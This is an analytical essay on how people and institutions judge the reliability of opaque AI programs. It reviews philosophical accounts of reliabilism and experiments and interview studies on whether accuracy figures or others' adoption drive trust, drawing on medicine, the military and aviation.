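Suppose a radiologist reads the report of a hospital's trial of a program and recommends the program. If the radiologist would recommend any program with those results, the recommendation adds no evidence beyond the report, just as a blind follower's agreement adds no evidence for a guru's opinion.

Now suppose the radiologist also looks at the films to see whether the program found small early tumours or only large ones. If the radiologist has a 0.9 probability of recommending a program that is good at finding early tumours, and a 0.3 probability of recommending one that isn't, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 3. It adds evidence beyond the report because the radiologist used information the report left out.

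Experts also affect what the tests show by deciding what counts as a failure, as with the competing definitions of sepsis. When there are few tests, there is little data to check experts' prior beliefs against, so those beliefs can matter more than the results, as they did in the calculation of how far driverless cars must go without a death.

### From simulations to medicine

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medical AI. Its example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the program is reliable, even though they cannot follow the calculation. The paper keeps the four sources but gives expert knowledge more weight, because doctors usually make the final decision and nobody has put all their expertise into software.

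Some critics of opaque programs would add a second program to explain the first. Durán and Jongsma reply that the second program may be just as opaque, so a doctor would need separate evidence that its explanations are correct. They still think such explanations can help show that the first program is reliable.

They also argue that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a program that predicts dangerous infections in premature babies flags 100 of them, and its record shows that about 20 will become ill. Giving all 100 antibiotics would expose about 80 to side effects for no benefit, while waiting for symptoms would delay treatment for the 20 or so who are sick. Doctors who choose differently can both accept the record and say that they are putting safety first. A longer record would make the 20% estimate more precise, but the doctors would still have to decide which harm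 to risk.

### A face classifier with 95% accuracy

In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán restates the theory, extends it to machine learning, and replaces the four sources with three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, such as accuracy on test data. The second is the program's connection to established science, including the expertise that went into it. The third is social, and covers how scientists and others test, debate and accept or reject the results.

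Durán writes that reliability is a propensity to give correct results, "not merely a matter of track record." A track record is still evidence about that propensity.

Durán's main example of misleading accuracy is a program from 2016 that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was about 95% accurate. When its developers, Wu and Zhang, retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán objects that the program used nothing that researchers know about crime, which depends on laws, economics and psychology as well as on individuals.

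He is right to reject the program, but its track record was weaker than it looked. Random labels would have ruined its accuracy even if it had been detecting a difference between the two sets of photographs unrelated to criminality. An unrealistically high share of the photographs, about 39%, showed people who were convicted or wanted. Suppose the program is right 95% of the time for both criminals and non-criminals, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It flags 95 of the criminals and 495 other people, so 84% of the people it flags are innocent. A criminologist's doubts would have been a good reason to look for such problems.

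Durán also discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had been a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement. A Danish hospital therefore could not have assumed from American hospitals' adoption that the program would suit its own practice. The comparison measures agreement with doctors rather than patient outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the program's recommendations or the doctors' judgements were right.

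The social indicator can provide evidence if people bring new information to the debate. BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical research and data on drugs, helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other doctors warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. According to Durán, the researchers accepted limits on who should take the drug, and later testing supported their belief in it. Counting the scientists who accepted baricitinib would not have revealed which patients it might harm.

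### Neither an instrument nor an expert

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the type of machine learning behind most programs that read images. But he argues that the familiar justifications don't apply to deep learning.

He thinks past accuracy alone does not justify relying on a model, because models that perform equally well on test data can behave very differently in use. Unusual cases can also be common in the real world, and nobody can read a model's learned rules to see which cases it will get wrong.

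A mercury thermometer is reliable because heat makes mercury expand, and it was just as reliable before anyone understood why. A simulation is reliable because scientists can justify its equations and its method of solving them. A deep learning model has no comparable physical process connecting its output to the world, and nobody derived its rules from known principles.

Duede argues that the comparison with experts fails too. A physicist can accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but only if somebody has checked the proof. He quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Even if a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them.

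If this is right, the 300 hospitals that adopted the X-ray program cannot be relying, even indirectly, on someone who knows why it is right. At best they are relying on someone who measured how often it is right, and if no one did, they have only each other's word.

The argument against relying on past accuracy is strongest when a developer has tested a program on its own data. A local trial is better evidence, because a random sample of the hospital's own films includes unusual cases about as often as they occur there. The 3/n rule works for such a sample even if nobody understands the program. Opacity matters more when conditions change, because the hospital gets little warning that the record no longer applies. Someone who understands a mercury thermometer knows that it will stop working at about -39°C, when the mercury freezes, but the hospital can't tell in advance which new scanner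 will cause errors in its program.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Google, gives the example of dragonflies, which find water by looking for polarised light. The method works well until they meet a pool of oil, which polarises light even more strongly than water does, and they land in it and get stuck.

The same paper suggests an objection to Duede's account of experts. An experienced bird-watcher may recognise a rare flycatcher at once without being able to explain how. We trust such people largely because they have been right before. Much of a radiologist's skill may be similar, though a radiologist can at least show a colleague a shadow on the film.

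### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected that being right most of the time does not make a system reliable. He argued that "statistically insignificant but serious errors" can be a reason to stop calling it reliable, even when they barely change its average.

A single error can tell us a lot. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that its program is sound. A sound program would report a tumour on a completely blank film once in 10 million films, and a defective one would do so once in 10,000. If this happens once in the 20,000 films of the trial, the result is about 136 times as probable with a defective program as with a sound one. The chance that the program is defective rises from 10% to 94%, although the error adds only one film in 20,000 to its measured error rate. This evidence still comes from the track record, but only if the record describes the errors as well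 as counting them.

Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that a serious error need not end our confidence in a system. He first proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been a random glitch, while an identical error suggests a systematic fault. This test is useful but limited, because many programs always give the same output for the same input, and repeating one input doesn't show how many others would also cause an error.

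If conditions have changed, Durán recommends suspending confidence until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. For example, a face-recognition system that worked well before the pandemic may fail when people wear masks. His advice is sensible, provided someone notices the change. If the evidence of reliability was wrong from the start, he says users must replace it with better evidence once that is available.

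Durán places the Ariane 5 failure in this last group, but it fits better with failures caused by changed conditions. The failure looks statistically insignificant only if we add Ariane 5's flight to the guidance unit's record on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's flight path, the unit would almost certainly have failed every time.

Sometimes nobody has thought to check for the problem. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán proposes that doctors and other members of the relevant community be able to override the program in such cases. But having more doctors use the program would not have helped Kathryn unless one of them had looked at her prescriptions.

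Durán worries that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory can provide. Any system in wide use will eventually make a serious error, so one such error can't always disqualify a system. A buyer can instead set a separate limit for serious errors, though it will take a long time to show that a system meets that limit.

### A right to challenge the result

Kathryn also needed a way to challenge her score. Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a program's output, but argue that it cannot morally justify using that output to make serious decisions about people. The people affected must be able to contest such a decision, and someone must be answerable for it.

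Smart and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The score reflects what happened to many other people with similar characteristics. A prisoner can't argue with the program or add circumstances that it leaves out. They propose surrounding such programs with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

Neither a long track record nor adoption by every court in the country would give a prisoner a way to appeal. A record could still help with an appeal, for instance by showing that the program overestimates the risk for older prisoners. Successful appeals could also expose errors that nobody had counted. Some errors would stay hidden, though, since a prisoner kept in jail because of a high score has no chance to show that the score was wrong.

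Smart and colleagues also think that the widespread adoption of machine learning shows that people implicitly accept reliabilism. They may overestimate how much adopters care about reliability. A hospital might buy a program because its neighbours did, and never measure how often it is wrong.

### Someone to hold accountable

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that science depends on trust between people, which is more than reliance. A colleague who fakes data betrays us, while a broken instrument can only disappoint us. Scientists can't check all of their colleagues' work, so they need colleagues who can take responsibility for it.

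Users of an ordinary instrument can trust someone who understands it, as people who cross a bridge trust the engineers who designed it. But Koskinen argues that nobody understands an opaque AI system well enough to take full, informed responsibility for how it works. She agrees that Durán and Formanek describe scientists' current practice well, but says they don't distinguish trust from reliance or address responsibility.

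But people can take responsibility for a product without fully understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked. Its manufacturers could still answer for its purity, and doctors for the doses they gave. Likewise, the developer of the X-ray program can answer for its training data and for reporting its tests honestly, and the hospital can answer for how it uses the results.

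This does not fully answer Koskinen's objection, because the program may contain value judgements that nobody chose. It might, for example, miss more cancers in women in exchange for fewer false alarms. A trial that counted both kinds of error separately for men and women could reveal this, and someone could then decide whether the trade-off was acceptable.

Koskinen's argument also applies to track records, because people produce them. The insurers' study of Waymo used Waymo's own figures for miles driven, and the early results for Epic's sepsis model depended on Epic's choice of definition. Anyone who relies on such figures is trusting the people who counted. Adoption by 300 hospitals can make this problem worse if each hospital assumes that another has checked the figures. A buyer should ask who counted the failures and whether that person will take responsibility for the count.

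## Which evidence changes people's choices in experiments

Most people who use an automated system never learn who counted its failures. They may see an accuracy figure, hear that many others use the system, or trust a doctor who vouches for it. Researchers can compare the effects of these kinds of evidence by giving people different information about the same system and recording who chooses to use it.

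### Paying for help in a maze

Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, had participants solve timed mazes for a reward. Before starting, participants could pay for help from an algorithm, which they knew would be imperfect. Some chose with no information about the algorithm. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, others learned its exact probability of success or the rate at which earlier participants had used it.

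Information about earlier users had a larger effect on adoption than information about accuracy. Physiological measurements suggested that knowing about earlier users also reduced participants' mental strain. This knowledge did not make people complacent, and those who had it paid more attention to the maze and did better than people who adopted the algorithm with no information.

The experiment's result depends on the figures that participants see, so it does not show that popularity is generally more persuasive than accuracy. Most people would probably find 95% adoption more impressive than 55% accuracy, but 99% accuracy more impressive than 40% adoption. The two percentages have no common scale, so similar numbers are not necessarily equally strong.

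An accuracy figure can also be hard to use. Suppose a solved maze pays $1, the algorithm costs 10 cents, and people who use it solve 75% of their mazes. Before the fee, someone who solves 50% alone would gain 25 cents per maze on average and should buy the help. Someone who solves 70% alone would gain only 5 cents and should refuse it. Participants who don't know how good they are at mazes can't tell whether to buy it.

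An adoption figure is easier to act on than a testing record because it shows how many earlier participants decided the algorithm's help was worth its price. But if they decided before trying the algorithm, they knew no more about it than a new participant does.

A fairer test would give everyone both figures and vary each one separately. Four groups might each see a different combination of 60% or 90% accuracy and 30% or 70% adoption. Researchers could then work out how much extra adoption has the same effect as a given gain in accuracy.

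### Popularity figures that carried no information

In *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, Judek (2023) varied only an algorithm's reported popularity and kept its accuracy the same. The 254 participants predicted a company's share price ten times and could base their bonus on the accuracy of either their own forecasts or the algorithm's. All learned that the algorithm had come within 10% of the true price in six cases out of ten. Half also learned that about 36% of earlier participants had used it, and the other half that about 71% had.

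In the first group 52% chose the algorithm, and in the second 65% did. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 25 percentage points, so popularity probably had some effect, but the estimate of its size is rough.

Both popularity figures, 36% and 71%, described the same algorithm. Judek had earlier asked 29 people to make the same choice, and split them into two halves by how much they liked dealing with technology. About five people in the half that liked technology more had used the algorithm, compared with about ten in the other half. The difference between the figures therefore came from who was in each half, and from chance, rather than from how well the algorithm worked.

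The more popular figure led people towards the better choice. Those who chose the algorithm earned an average bonus of 83 cents, compared with 51 cents for those who relied on their own forecasts. But the same figure might have led them towards a bad algorithm just as easily.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used popularity figures with even less basis in fact. They showed 4,927 Americans answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants also saw the percentage of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful. The researchers chose this percentage at random, from 65% to 95% for positive feedback and from 5% to 35% for negative. High figures raised trust in the answers and low ones reduced it. Because the figures were random, they had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and gave no reason to trust an answer more or less, but participants had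 no way of knowing that.

Li and Aral also tested two features that look more like evidence of accuracy. Adding references increased trust, and invalid or broken references increased it as much as valid ones. Highlighting passages to show the AI's confidence level reduced trust, even when the confidence was high. A developer who wanted people to trust a search tool would therefore do better to add references, even invalid ones, than to show the AI's confidence levels.

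Other social signals have had less effect. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) tested whether people rely more on a program that tends to agree with them. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, then saw a program's prediction and could revise their own. On ten difficult cases, the researchers arranged for the program to agree with the participant nine times, five times or once. The amount of agreement made almost no difference to how often participants followed the program later. Agreement did make people more confident in their predictions, but only if they never found out what had happened to the defendants.

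### A specialist or an AI clinic

A larger experiment on medical diagnosis produced a slightly different pattern from the maze experiment. For *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,675 American adults in early 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT. Participants imagined that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and chose between a human specialist and a clinic where an AI system would make the diagnosis. In results weighted to match the American population, 47% chose the AI clinic.

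The researchers randomly added statements to the story. In one, the patient's own doctor said that studies in leading journals had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. In another, meant to present the AI as the established choice, the doctor had been recommending the clinic to all patients "for some time" and the nurse had already confirmed available appointments. The odds ratio was 1.48 for the first statement and 1.25 for the second.

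The odds of choosing the AI clinic are the number of people who choose it divided by the number who don't. If 40 people in 100 would choose it with neither statement, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.48 gives 0.99, so about 50 in 100 would choose it after the statement about accuracy. Multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.83, or about 45 in 100.

The 95% intervals are 1.24 to 1.77 for accuracy and 1.05 to 1.50 for the recommendation. Neither includes 1, so both statements probably had some effect. The intervals overlap, but that does not settle whether the effects differ, because two estimates can be significantly different even when their intervals overlap slightly. A better check is to divide one odds ratio by the other:

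1.48 / 1.25 ≈ 1.18, with a 95% interval of about 0.92 to 1.52

This interval includes 1, so the two statements may have been equally persuasive. Judek's popularity figures give an odds ratio of about 1.7, which is higher than either, but the interval runs from about 1.05 to 2.9.

The recommendation was also a poor test of popularity. A patient might accept it because the doctor is an expert, because an appointment is ready, or because other patients have presumably gone there, and only the last reason is social proof. Every participant had also read that the AI learned from "tens of thousands of patients worldwide", so even those who saw no recommendation knew that many people had used it.

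The accuracy statement, by contrast, was about as strong as it could be. It came from the patient's doctor, cited leading journals and made clear which option was more accurate. Many people still chose the specialist. In earlier interviews with 24 patients, most said they would rather see only an oncologist, although the interviewers had described the AI as more accurate.

The effects also seemed to differ between groups. The recommendation had an odds ratio of 1.63 among Asian Americans and 0.91 among Black Americans. Each of these groups had fewer than 500 people, and the researchers compared five groups on many factors, so some gaps of this size would probably appear by chance.

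### Choosing between 36,000 imaginary visits

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. They used a conjoint survey, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs, for a total of 36,000 visit descriptions. The researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a visit, averaged over all the other features.

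| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
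| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 points |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and that performance above specialist level was nearly three times as important as FDA approval. But that effect, 32.5 points, is measured against an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. Improving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 - 19.1), which is less than the effect of having a clinician present and not much more than that of FDA approval.

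The clinician had a large effect in the conjoint survey, while the doctor's promise to explain the results made no significant difference in the earlier survey, which surprised Robertson and colleagues. These findings need not conflict, because the imaginary doctor in the earlier survey promised to explain the results from either clinic, which gave patients no particular reason to prefer the AI. A clinician was present at only some of the visits in the conjoint survey, so the clinician's presence could affect the choice directly.

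Local certification had the smallest effect of the three kinds of approval, even though a local check can show whether the AI works on the hospital's own patients. This may be because people recognised the names of the FDA and the Mayo Clinic. A hospital that runs a careful silent trial might therefore reassure its patients less than one that buys a program with a famous institution's approval.

The survey did not vary the AI's popularity, so it can't show how patients would respond to learning that 300 hospitals use it. Respondents also saw the AI's performance stated as fact beside that of the alternative, which patients rarely see in a real clinic.

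### Three routes to trust

Lee and See distinguish three ways people come to trust automation. In the analytic process, people reason from evidence about what the system does and how well it does it. In the analogical process, they judge it by its reputation or by the group it belongs to, as someone might trust an unfamiliar pharmacist because pharmacists are usually competent. The affective process is based on feelings, such as unease about a machine making a diagnosis. Analytic reasoning takes the most effort, so people who lack time or knowledge tend to depend more on the other two.

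This could explain much of the difference between the experiments. In the maze experiment, people had to weigh the algorithm's accuracy against its price and their own ability. Earlier users' choices offered an easier way to decide, which fits the lower mental strain that Alexander and colleagues measured. Judek's participants faced a similar difficulty, since they knew how often the algorithm's forecasts came within 10% but not how often their own would. Their forecasts were off by an average of 18.5%, compared with 8.6% for the algorithm's.

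In the medical surveys, the researchers described the AI as better than a specialist, so participants only had to believe the comparison rather than make it themselves. If this explanation is right, accuracy figures should influence people more when they include a comparison with the alternative. The experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm* offer some support. When people had feedback on their own accuracy and knew the algorithm's, most asked for its help on harder items and relied on their own judgement for easier ones.

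However, *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues as evidence that people often remain indifferent between an AI's advice and a human's even after learning that the AI performs better. The maze and medical experiments differed in their stakes and rewards, and either difference could have affected the results. Their participants were members of the public, while those in a later War College experiment were military officers.

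Most of the messages probably worked in more than one way. The statement that the AI was more accurate gave people something to reason about, but it also came from a trusted doctor. One message in the AI clinic survey seems to have worked mainly through emotion. When the clinic promised a 45-minute interview with a counsellor who would listen to the patient's views, the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.27, about as much as with the doctor's recommendation. The interview might help with treatment, but the researchers did not say that it made the diagnosis more accurate.

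Participants' existing trust in AI companies also predicted their choices. On a scale from -5 to 5, each extra point of trust was associated with 1.29 times the odds of choosing the AI clinic. A two-point difference corresponded to 1.66 times the odds, a larger difference than the accuracy statement made. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so this association may reflect other differences between people.

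### Following others to avoid regret

People may also follow others because they expect to regret a failure less if they did what everyone else was doing. Kornowicz and colleagues tested this by asking participants in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee sees that either colleagues or a manager usually ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. The employee then follows or ignores their example, and the client dislikes the resulting report. Participants rated the regret they would feel.

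Participants reported more regret when the employee had gone against the usual practice. They also regretted using the AI more than asking the analyst, but less so when using AI was normal at the firm. It made no significant difference whether the example came from colleagues or the manager.

Participants also blamed the AI less than the human analyst for bad advice, which increased their regret about choosing the AI. An employee can share the blame for poor advice with an analyst, but may feel solely responsible for having used an AI.

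The story fixed the employee's decision in advance, so the experiment measured regret rather than choice. Kornowicz and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 2022 one by Bogard and Shu, in which people's aversion to algorithms reversed when using an algorithm was the norm.

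## How doctors, officers and engineers weigh the two

The volunteers in those experiments mostly made choices about imaginary or unfamiliar systems. Doctors, pilots and engineers may use one system for years, see some of its mistakes and be held responsible for them. They can build up their own record of how it performs, but they may also follow their colleagues' habits.

### A chest X-ray tool in a Singapore clinic

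Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore. The clinic had begun using Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, in January 2025. When the program classes a film as normal, the doctor can act on that result at once, and a radiologist reports on the film by the next day. Films it classes as abnormal go to a radiologist the same day. Because a radiologist reads every film, the clinic can call a patient back if the program and the doctor both missed something.

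One of the doctors asked for the evidence she would expect for any other medical test: the program's sensitivity, its specificity (the share of normal films it correctly clears) and the reference diagnosis used to calculate both figures. Another said that hearing about the program's high sensitivity at a briefing had reassured her about the films it classed as normal.

In an earlier test, the clinic's team had lowered the program's threshold so that it would miss fewer abnormal films. It then caught 93.2% of abnormal films and cleared 71.7% of normal ones, and a "normal" result was right 91.3% of the time. That last figure depends on how many films are abnormal, and the results imply that about half were in this test. A "normal" result would be right 96% of the time if 30% of films were abnormal, but only 82% of the time if 70% were.

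Over ten weeks in 2025, the program classed 410 of the clinic's 587 films (70%) as abnormal. If it was performing as it had in the test, about 64% of the films were really abnormal. Otherwise, it was raising more false alarms than the test had suggested. The doctors complained that it "overcalled", but a program that wrongly flags 28% of normal films would prompt that complaint anyway. The study did not measure the program's accuracy during the pilot, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

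The doctors also valued a trial period in which they could see the program's outputs while radiologists reported as usual. Such a trial is more informative for the clinic than for any one doctor. One doctor estimated that he ordered about two chest X-rays a day, or 80 in 40 working days. If half were abnormal, a program with a 7% miss rate on abnormal films would miss about three, and one with a 14% rate about six. A doctor could easily mistake one program for the other. The whole clinic takes 300 to 450 films a month, so in two months it would see about 26 misses at the lower rate or 52 at the higher. That difference would be hard to overlook if someone added up the misses.

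### Following colleagues

Colleagues influenced some of the Singapore doctors too. One described a "herd effect" and said she might be put off the program if many others were not using it. Another said he would want to use it more if the rest of the team found it useful. A third warned that wide use "doesn't necessarily mean that it's correct", and pointed out that she would be the one who had to call the patient back. A fourth thought wide use might help a doctor defend a mistake in court.

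The herd effect can spread decisions that were not based on accuracy. One doctor in the study saw no need for the program because he thought an hour and a half was a reasonable wait for a radiologist's report. A colleague who avoided the program because this doctor did would be relying on his opinion about waiting times.

Doctors also heard stories about the program from colleagues. One had heard that it spotted a collapsed lung and that the patient then received care. One such story is weak evidence, because a program that catches 93% of collapsed lungs is only 1.3 times as likely to catch the next one as a program that catches 70%. The evidence is weaker still if doctors talk about the program's successes more than its misses.

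Kuang and colleagues concluded from the doctors' own accounts that their willingness to try the program depended mainly on whether they understood its purpose, saw a problem it might solve and were open to change. Once they had used it, its accuracy and usefulness mattered more. The researchers interviewed only doctors who had used the program at least once, and those who never tried it might have given different reasons.

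The clinic's backing helped the program gain doctors' trust at the start, because many of them assumed that someone had validated it thoroughly before the clinic introduced it. The clinic had tested the program, but a doctor who trusts whatever the clinic introduces would have been just as confident if it hadn't.

### What interview counts can show

Two other interview studies counted how many doctors mentioned each reason for trusting AI. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had worked with AI. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and trainees in 2020 and 2021 about ARGUS, a program meant to rule out disease in the arteries that supply the heart. These doctors had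 not yet used ARGUS in practice.

| Reason mentioned | Radiologists (of 18) | Heart doctors (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability or validity | 17 | 10 |
| Trials, statistics or peer-reviewed papers | 11 | no separate count |
| Colleagues' opinions or use | 10 | 5 |
| Institution behind the system | 16 | no count |
| Good personal experience with the system | no count | 3 |

In both studies, more doctors mentioned accuracy than mentioned colleagues, but this does not show how much weight they gave to either. A doctor who mentions both adds one to each count, even if one matters ten times as much to that doctor as the other. Drogt and colleagues warn against reading their counts as measures of importance. The samples are also very small. Even if the 11 heart doctors had been a random sample, which they weren't, 5 out of 11 would be consistent with between 17% and 77% of all heart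 doctors.

A bigger problem with comparing accuracy to colleagues' opinions is that accuracy is something doctors want from a system, while asking a colleague is one way to find out whether the system has it. A radiologist could call accuracy the most important factor and learn about it entirely from a friend at another hospital. A fairer comparison is between published evidence of performance, which 11 radiologists mentioned, and colleagues' opinions, which 10 mentioned.

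Colleagues' opinions can also rest on very different evidence. The radiologists particularly valued good experiences reported by peers they respected or knew personally. Such a report can be close to a small track record if the peer has used the program for a year and noticed its mistakes, but not if the peer has only bought it.

Adoption by reputable hospitals also increased the radiologists' trust, though Chupetlovska and colleagues do not say how many mentioned it. Two radiologists said that a reputable institution might persuade them to try a system, but that the system's accuracy and reliability would decide whether they adopted it. The Singapore doctors gave similar accounts.

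Drogt and colleagues point out a paradox in which nobody will start using a program if everyone waits for colleagues to use it. One heart doctor in their study said it would be reassuring if the whole of the Netherlands used ARGUS. In turn, 8 of the 20 patients in the study said they would trust the program if their doctor did.

### Proof in their own hospital

Doctors in Jordan had particular reasons to distrust results from elsewhere. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers. Some had experience with AI or similar software, while others mainly discussed tools they expected to see in future. A senior cardiologist said they would not fully trust a system until it had proved safe "in our patients and in our hospital."

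An infectious disease specialist explained that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics than bacteria in the United States, so a program that learned from American prescriptions might recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist pointed out that many Jordanian patients take herbal remedies without telling their doctors. A program that checks for dangerous drug combinations can't account for a remedy missing from the patient's record.

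These are objections to foreign adoption as well as to foreign test results, as with IBM's Watson for Oncology in South Korea and Denmark.

A senior nurse said they would trust a tool if the hospital declared it verified and safe, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." Leaving the evaluation to the hospital is sensible if it has run the local test that the cardiologist wanted. But if the hospital adopted the tool only because other hospitals had, the nurse is unknowingly relying on their adoption rather than on a test.

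Experience seemed to matter too. A doctor in their second year of emergency medicine found it reassuring to think of AI as a silent supervisor. The same idea worried a consultant surgeon, because a junior doctor may not feel able to question a confident wrong answer. In all, 17 of the 22 raised concerns about confident errors, though Abu Assab and colleagues give no count of those who wanted local proof.

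### When radiologists have to choose

*Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) reports a choice experiment with 114 German radiologists. Each radiologist saw ten pairs of hypothetical tools and could pick one tool from each pair or neither. The tools differed in task, quality, time savings, price and supplier, so the radiologists had to weigh these features against each other. In an interview, people can ask for accuracy, speed, a low price and a trusted supplier without giving anything up.

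In the experiment, the German radiologists cared more about saving time than about detecting more abnormalities, and the supplier made no significant difference to their choices. In the interviews in Amsterdam and Zurich, 16 of 18 radiologists said that the institution behind a system affected their trust. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the interviewed radiologists preferred universities and hospitals to companies, and the experiment offered only tools from an equipment manufacturer, a software supplier or a start-up.

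The finding about time is also limited to tools at least as good as the radiologist at finding abnormalities, since the experiment included no others. Von Wedel and Hagist had planned to include worse tools, but dropped them because the five radiologists who helped design the survey avoided any tool described that way. Radiologists therefore seem to have treated this level of accuracy as a minimum requirement, and among tools that met it, they cared more about speed than about further gains in accuracy.

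The survey stated each tool's quality as a fact, so the radiologists did not have to judge a testing record. It also did not mention how many other radiologists used each tool.

### Officers and foreign adopters

In October 2023, Lushenko ran an experiment with American military officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train senior officers (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers read descriptions of a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against a powerful enemy, and rated their trust in the technology. The descriptions varied in who else used it.

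The descriptions varied in nine attributes: platform type, purpose, precision, degree of human control, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and another country that had adopted the technology. The officers used a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale is worth 0.25.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
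|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Another country as adopter | Saudi Arabia as adopter | no clear effect |

Maximum precision raised trust by a little less than half a step. But the officers read only that the technology was precise, not how anyone had measured its precision. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system that worked without a human. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim would take about 60 tests without an error, and the experiment did not show whether officers would have asked for such tests.

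The number of civilian deaths is closer to a track record, because it describes what happened when the army used the technology. It had the largest effect, more than a full step. But civilian deaths are also a moral harm, and an officer might reject a technology over them even if it worked exactly as designed. The effect therefore does not show how strongly officers respond to evidence of unreliability.

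The experiment found no effect from other adopters, but it was a weak test of whether social proof influences officers, because they never compared a technology that many armies used with one that nobody else had. Every description named China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia as an adopter. Lushenko included the attribute to find out whether rivalry with other powers makes officers trust AI more.

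Foreign adoption can raise some officers' trust and lower others'. An officer might take China's adoption as a sign that the technology works, but one officer wrote in a comment that China might also have developed ways to counter it. If similar numbers of officers reacted in each way, the average effect would be close to zero even if most of them cared who had adopted the technology.

A better test would use adopters whose experience the officers could learn from. It might vary how many American units used the technology and whether those units had recorded its failures. If officers trusted the technology more when 50 units used it than when two did, even if the units had kept no record of failures, that would be social proof.

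### Test pilots and the ground

Test pilots can gather their own evidence before a system enters service. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 American test pilots who had worked on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for the F-16 fighter. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

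The system takes over from the pilot when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash. Test pilots helped set that margin by flying towards terrain and rating their anxiety. Pilots dislike a system that takes over needlessly, and these pilots trusted this one more because it did not act before they would have.

Eleven of them graphed how their trust had changed. Most began by trusting the system less than they thought its abilities justified. The gap narrowed as they gained experience, but their trust ended slightly below that level. The graph compares their trust with their own opinion of the system, so it can't show whether that opinion was correct. If a pilot had seen 50 recoveries without a failure, the 3/n rule would show only that the system fails in less than 6% of recoveries.

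The pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology they had not yet flown with if a fellow pilot presented it than if an engineer or manager did. A high opinion of its developers also raised this initial trust.

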